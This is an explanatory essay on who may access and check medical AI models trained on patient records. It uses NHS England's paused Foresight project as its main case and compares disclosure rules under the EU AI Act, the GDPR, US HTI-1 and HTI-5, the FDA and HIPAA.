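Foresight is probably the largest test so far of what to do with a model trained on health records. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The records cover more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including hospital admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations. The aim was to predict events such as hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC's May 2025 announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

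NHS England did not publish Foresight. The records and the trained model stayed in its Secure Data Environment, a computer system where approved researchers can work with records but cannot take anything out without a check. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the records, the model or its outputs. The researchers built Foresight on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, but Meta had no access to patient data, as Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*.

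These restrictions did not prevent a dispute, because the main complaint was about permission. NHS England had collected patient records from general practitioners (GPs) under a government direction for the COVID-19 response. The committee that represents GPs on such matters said nobody had told it that the data were being used to train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). In June 2025 the Royal College of General Practitioners said the committee wanted NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project.

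In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, the campaign group medConfidential tried to reconstruct the approvals from official minutes. It found no sign that NHS England's independent advisory group had reviewed Foresight. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that arranged the researchers' access, had its own approval board. According to the minutes of 5 June, NHS England suspended Foresight and ended this separate approval route. The advisory group then looked at other projects that HDR UK had already approved and did not support most of them. medConfidential is a hostile critic, but the advisory group's response suggests that HDR UK's route was less strict.

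The two sides also disagreed about whether the records were anonymous. DESIblitz quotes an NHS England spokesperson as saying that they were, and that data-protection law therefore did not apply. medConfidential replies that NHS England had only replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, and left the dates of medical events unchanged. Those dates alone are probably enough to identify a woman who has given birth three times.

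Anyone who knows when a woman's children were born could use those dates to find the rest of her history in a set of health records. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. If all of them had a second child at some point in a period of 1,000 days, only one or two would share both dates, and a third birth would almost certainly separate them. In MIMIC-IV, each patient's dates are shifted by a random amount, which reduces this risk but preserves the gaps between events.

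The example is about the records and doesn't show whether Foresight would complete this woman's history from three dates. But ZME Science reported that Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, accepted that with such rich data it is hard to be certain nobody could be identified. Keeping the model inside NHS England's secure data environment was a sensible response to that uncertainty.

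medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, an angry article from 2026, reports that the ICO accepted assurances that Foresight was a COVID-19 project and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data. The ICO's investigation report does not seem to be public. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to its own log (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

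In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint. According to passages that medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model, including on the full data, and calculated how well it predicted before NHS England stopped their access. They had not yet asked to take those results out of the secure environment, so outsiders cannot check how accurate Foresight is, let alone what training data it has memorised. A new government direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the GP data, but medConfidential reports that the project is still paused and that nobody has submitted it for the advisory group's approval.

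The secure environment protected the records from outsiders, but it was not evidence that the researchers had permission to use them. Before training began, NHS England could have published the project's purpose, its data sources and the record of who approved it. This would have given GPs and patients the information they wanted without revealing anyone's medical history.

### Four ways to give researchers access

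Whoever controls a model can publish it, let approved people download it, let them use it in a secure environment, or only answer queries with it.

| Access | What researchers can check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The parameters and the model's behaviour, with any method | Whatever anyone can extract, now or later, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Gated download | The same, but only for people who sign an agreement | The same to those people, and to anyone who gets a copy from them |
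| Secure environment | The same, and the training records too if the keeper allows it | Patients' data to approved researchers, and to others only if a check on outputs fails |
| Query-only | Errors and disclosures that prompts can bring out, but not the mechanism | Whatever prompts can bring out, though the keeper can limit, log and filter them |

Openly releasing a model gives outsiders the most freedom, but they can measure memorisation only if they can also compare the generated notes with the real ones. Tonekaboni and colleagues could test EHRMamba2 because they could get its training records. Access to these records is restricted. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), for example, used MIMIC-IV through credentialed access under a data use agreement. If a hospital published a model but kept its training records secret, attackers could still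 probe the model, while auditors could not check whether its output copied real notes.

Limiting users to queries doesn't make a model safe. Ronaghi and colleagues used only prompts to recover information about abortions and HIV infections. But a hospital that runs the model itself can block prompts that look like the opening of a clinical note and scan outputs for details that could identify patients.

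A secure environment suits auditors best because they can examine the parameters and the training records together, but other researchers have to trust the auditors. Ronaghi and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping all the clinical text inside a protected system but publishing their code, so that another team can repeat the tests on its own model and notes.

The staff of a secure environment also have to decide what may leave it. They can check a table of results by eye, but not a model file of several gigabytes that may contain fragments of patients' histories. HDR UK lists two British projects on this problem, SACRO-ML and GRAIMatter. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential proposes avoiding the problem by releasing the findings and keeping the model inside. For example, researchers could report that a drug works better for a certain group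 of patients, which other doctors can test and challenge. This works well for research, but a hospital that wants the model's prediction for an individual patient would need at least query access.

On this evidence, nobody should publish the parameters of a model trained on identifiable notes. The case is less clear for models trained on de-identified coded records. EHRMamba2 passed most of its tests, but those tests were fairly easy, and a release is permanent. Someone who downloads a model today can still attack it in ten years, using better methods and appointment lists stolen in the meantime. A developer who still wants to publish should consider differentially private training and, before release, compare patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, as Ronaghi and colleagues did.

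## What European and American law requires developers to disclose

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to publish a medical model's parameters or the patient records they trained it on. Laws in both places mostly require descriptions of the model, such as its purpose, its accuracy and the kinds of patients whose data it was trained on. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand more, but they usually must keep it confidential. The disclosures required by law are therefore less dangerous for patients than publishing a model file, but they also give outsiders less to check.

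### Instructions for hospitals under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A commercial alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to approve before anyone can sell it in Europe.

Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer here is the hospital. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions to include the system's purpose, its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the ways staff can oversee it. The developer must describe the training data, or the system's performance for particular groups, only "when appropriate", and supply information for interpreting an output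 only "where applicable".

Interpreting a model's output is easier than interpreting the model itself. A neural network with a good post-hoc explanation could probably comply, so the Act does not require hospitals to use the readable models that Rudin recommends for such decisions.

Even a description can reveal private information about patients if the groups are small. Suppose the instructions report that a sepsis alert was tested on two pregnant patients and had a sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, of 50%. That is possible only if both women had sepsis, so anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of them learns her diagnosis. The developer can avoid this by merging small groups or omitting the figure, but then doctors cannot see how well the alert works for pregnant women.

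Developers must also write much more detailed technical documentation under Article 11, covering the system's design, the origin of its training data and its test results. This documentation is for regulators, who can also examine the training data and can demand the source code if they have no other way to determine whether the system complies. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the outside body that approves a system can see the trained model's parameters, but only as a last resort. Article 78 requires everyone who receives such material to protect trade secrets, secure the material against intruders and delete what they no longer need.

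Developers do not yet have to do any of this. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. On 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, the EU published a regulation postponing both, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, and says companies were still waiting for the technical standards. Medical devices are in the later group, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. Some transparency duties from Article 50 have applied since August 2026, but they mainly concern telling people they are talking to a machine or looking at generated content.

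Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, but not to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Patients could therefore ask for an explanation if a triage system sent them to the back of the queue in an emergency department, but apparently not if a ward's alert system missed their sepsis.

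### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Patients may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from explaining any further.

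The Court held that the GDPR gave her a right to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach its result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company can give this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, without revealing its formula. The full judgment, available from the legal archive BAILII, adds that the law does not necessarily require "disclosure of the full algorithm".

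A company cannot refuse to give an explanation just by invoking a trade secret, and the Court held that Austria could not keep a general rule allowing such refusals. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure suits medicine well because proving that an explanation is accurate could require other patients' records.

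The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that a score can be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A doctor who examines a patient after a sepsis alert is probably making her own decision, but the patient would have a stronger claim if staff always followed the alert.

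### When a trained model counts as personal data

Privacy law can also prevent a developer from publishing a model, because the GDPR applies to the parameters themselves if they contain personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board of national privacy authorities issued at the Irish regulator's request, considers a model anonymous only if it passes a two-part test. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, must both be "insignificant" for "any data subject". The test takes into account every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use and whatever else they may know.

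Because the test applies to every person, a hospital cannot show that its model is anonymous by reporting only an average. In the invented example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, the average hid the exposure of the man with his heart on the right side. His exposure would presumably count, because the Board names membership inference as one way to get information out of a model.

The test concerns only people whose data the developers used, so the general link between gene and dose in the warfarin model would not make that model personal data. But an insurer who used the model to guess a customer's gene would still be processing that customer's data and would need a legal basis.

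Whether a model is anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. The Board accepts that regulators might reach different conclusions about a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack, and an internal one that only employees can access. The same model might therefore count as anonymous inside a hospital but not after the hospital posts it online. In 2025 the Court of Justice held similarly in *EDPS v SRB* that coded records can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

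If a medical model is not anonymous, publishing it discloses health data. The developer then needs both a general legal basis and one of the narrow exceptions for sensitive data. Consent from every patient would qualify, but few hospitals could obtain it for tens of thousands of old records. Another hospital that wanted to use the model would have to carry out an appropriate check that the developer had trained it lawfully.

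It remains uncertain whether particular medical models count as personal data. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the Board's opinion does not cover sensitive categories of data, which include health data. Under the Board's general test, a language model that can complete a patient's note from an appointment reminder is almost certainly personal data. The LORIS formula probably is not, because the attack on it identified a cohort but no individuals. Regulators have to decide case by case for models in between. The Board counts differential privacy in a developer's favour but does not specify a sufficient value of ε.

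### The American label for prediction software

American hospitals have had a more specific list of required disclosures than Article 13 provides, but they are about to lose it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies hospitals' patient-record software, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required certified software that supplies a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes" of that tool.

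The rule covers models that "derive relationships from training data", according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Examples in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) range from established risk scores to large language models. The 31 attributes summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known limits, its training data, how the developer tested it, how well it performs and who will maintain it. A hospital could learn from them, for example, that a developer had trained a sepsis alert only on adults. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

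The source attributes include no model parameters or patient records, so hospitals learned a good deal from the label with little loss of anyone's privacy. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

Within a year of the requirement taking effect, ONC proposed to drop it. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all of the source attribute requirements, also called AI "model card" requirements, according to ONC's official summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*.

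The final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, stopped short of the overhaul the agency had proposed and removed only 14 criteria, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. But it still removed the requirement for model cards and the duty to manage risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so model cards remain legally required until then.

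ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the medical-device regulator and anti-discrimination rules. The first point is probably true and fits what health professionals told Aranovich and Matulionyte. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some identified the label's real readers as the hospital teams that buy software and monitor its safety. A label can be useful to those teams even if no doctor reads it. Hospitals can still demand the same information in contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist.

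### The FDA and HIPAA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles that define transparency as how clearly a developer communicates a device's purpose, development, performance and, where available, logic to the people who need the information. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that labels describe the training and test data, performance in different groups of patients and known limitations. These are recommendations, and they do not include publishing a model's parameters.

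Transparency can also exempt software from FDA regulation. Under a 2016 US law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A readable formula could meet this condition much more easily than a black box. Sepsis alarms have generally counted as devices. The FDA used one as an example of a device in its 2022 guidance, and in 2024 it authorised a tool called Sepsis ImmunoScore. However, it relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, and many tools built into patient record software fall outside its review.

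The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with identifiable patient data. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to the records. Its regulations do not mention trained models, but presumably it does not apply to a model trained on de-identified records either.

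The answer is less clear if the hospital trains the model on identifiable records. HIPAA protects health information when there is a reasonable basis to believe it could identify someone. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on notes with names and dates would probably meet that description, because it could produce passages from a named patient's notes. It would be much harder to argue that four regression coefficients could identify someone.

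Unlike the European test, the 18-identifier method applies only to the records before training, not to what the model retains. Under HIPAA, an American hospital could probably publish a model like Sarkar and colleagues', which revealed whether a given patient's records were in its training data even though the records had been de-identified. A European hospital would first have to show that the risk was insignificant for every patient.

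### One sepsis alert under each set of rules

Suppose a company trains a sepsis model on the records of 40,000 patients and sells it to a hospital. One night the model estimates that a woman on a ward has a 34% risk of sepsis. This is above the hospital's 30% threshold, so an alarm sounds. The table shows what different people could learn about the model or the alert.

| Rules | The patient | Her doctors and the hospital | Regulators | The public |
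|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from August 2028 | Nothing, unless the tool is also an emergency triage system | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks and oversight | Documentation and training data; code or parameters as a last resort | Nothing about the model's internals |
| GDPR | Her data and score, and an explanation if the decision was automated | No additional information | Whatever they need to investigate | Nothing; the developer needs legal grounds to publish a model that is not anonymous |
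| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Nothing directly | The 31 source attributes | Evidence that the software complies | A summary of how the developer manages risks |
| FDA, if the alert is a device | Usually nothing directly | The device's labelling | A description of the model and its test results | A summary of the FDA's decision |
| HIPAA | Her record, probably including the score | The records they need to treat her | The records they need to investigate a complaint | Nothing that identifies a patient |

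None of these rules gives the public access to parameters or patient records. After 28 December, the hospital will get the information in the HTI-1 row only if the company volunteers it or a contract requires it.

The explanation in the GDPR row needs the most care. Suppose the hospital writes to the woman that if her lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis, had been 1.8 mmol/L instead of 3.1, her risk would have been 22% and the alarm would not have sounded. If the model is a logistic regression, anyone who knows both percentages can work out its coefficient for lactate, just as they could from a pair of queries, and could work out the rest of the formula from a few more letters. The company would object to this, but the letter would contain no information about other patients unless the hospital had built the comparison from a real patient's record. The hospital could reveal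 less by writing only that a lactate of 1.8 would not have triggered the alarm. The woman would still learn how a change in her data would have altered the result, as the Court suggested.

### Whether anyone can check a description

Dun & Bradstreet told an Austrian woman that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet its actual assessment had led a mobile phone operator to conclude that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court that referred the case to the EU Court of Justice thought that explanations like this could be worthless. An expert appointed by the court said that she needed the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court argued that without such information, companies could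 give false explanations and nobody would know. Critics of the secrecy around tools like COMPAS similarly worry that regulators will accept explanations in place of disclosure.

The Court of Justice required the company to explain the procedure it had actually applied, including why the two results differed, but did not give the woman who complained a right to all of this material. It gave authorities and courts the job of examining anything confidential. This arrangement is reasonable in principle, because a judge can compare an explanation with the formula and with other people's scores without disclosing those people's data to her.

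Enforcement was slow. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the company gave the claimant no further information, and Vienna's city council refused to enforce the decision because it considered the company's duty fulfilled. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after the first ruling and sent the case back to Vienna. A patient who wanted to know why an alert had missed her sepsis could not rely on such a slow process to make the ward safer for the next patient.

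Hospitals can check many claims faster by comparing a model's predictions with patients' outcomes. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this for a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of record software. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers didn't need the model's parameters, but they did need its scores, the patients' outcomes and Epic's own figures for comparison. This is one reason to require developers to state their figures.

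A more recent example is Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. In the trial's first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved. It did not announce this, and the public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records. These problems came to light without anyone examining the inside of a model, but only because officials had checked and a court case made the results public.

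Comparing predictions with outcomes still misses some errors. Suppose a sepsis alert treats an order for antibiotics as a warning sign. It would score well because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, but it would often tell them nothing new. Accuracy tests missed the asthma error in the pneumonia project for a similar reason. A list of the model's inputs would let the hospital's doctors notice the problem without revealing any patient's information. From August 2028, European developers will have to describe the inputs "when appropriate". An American hospital that wants the list will have to ask for it before signing the contract.
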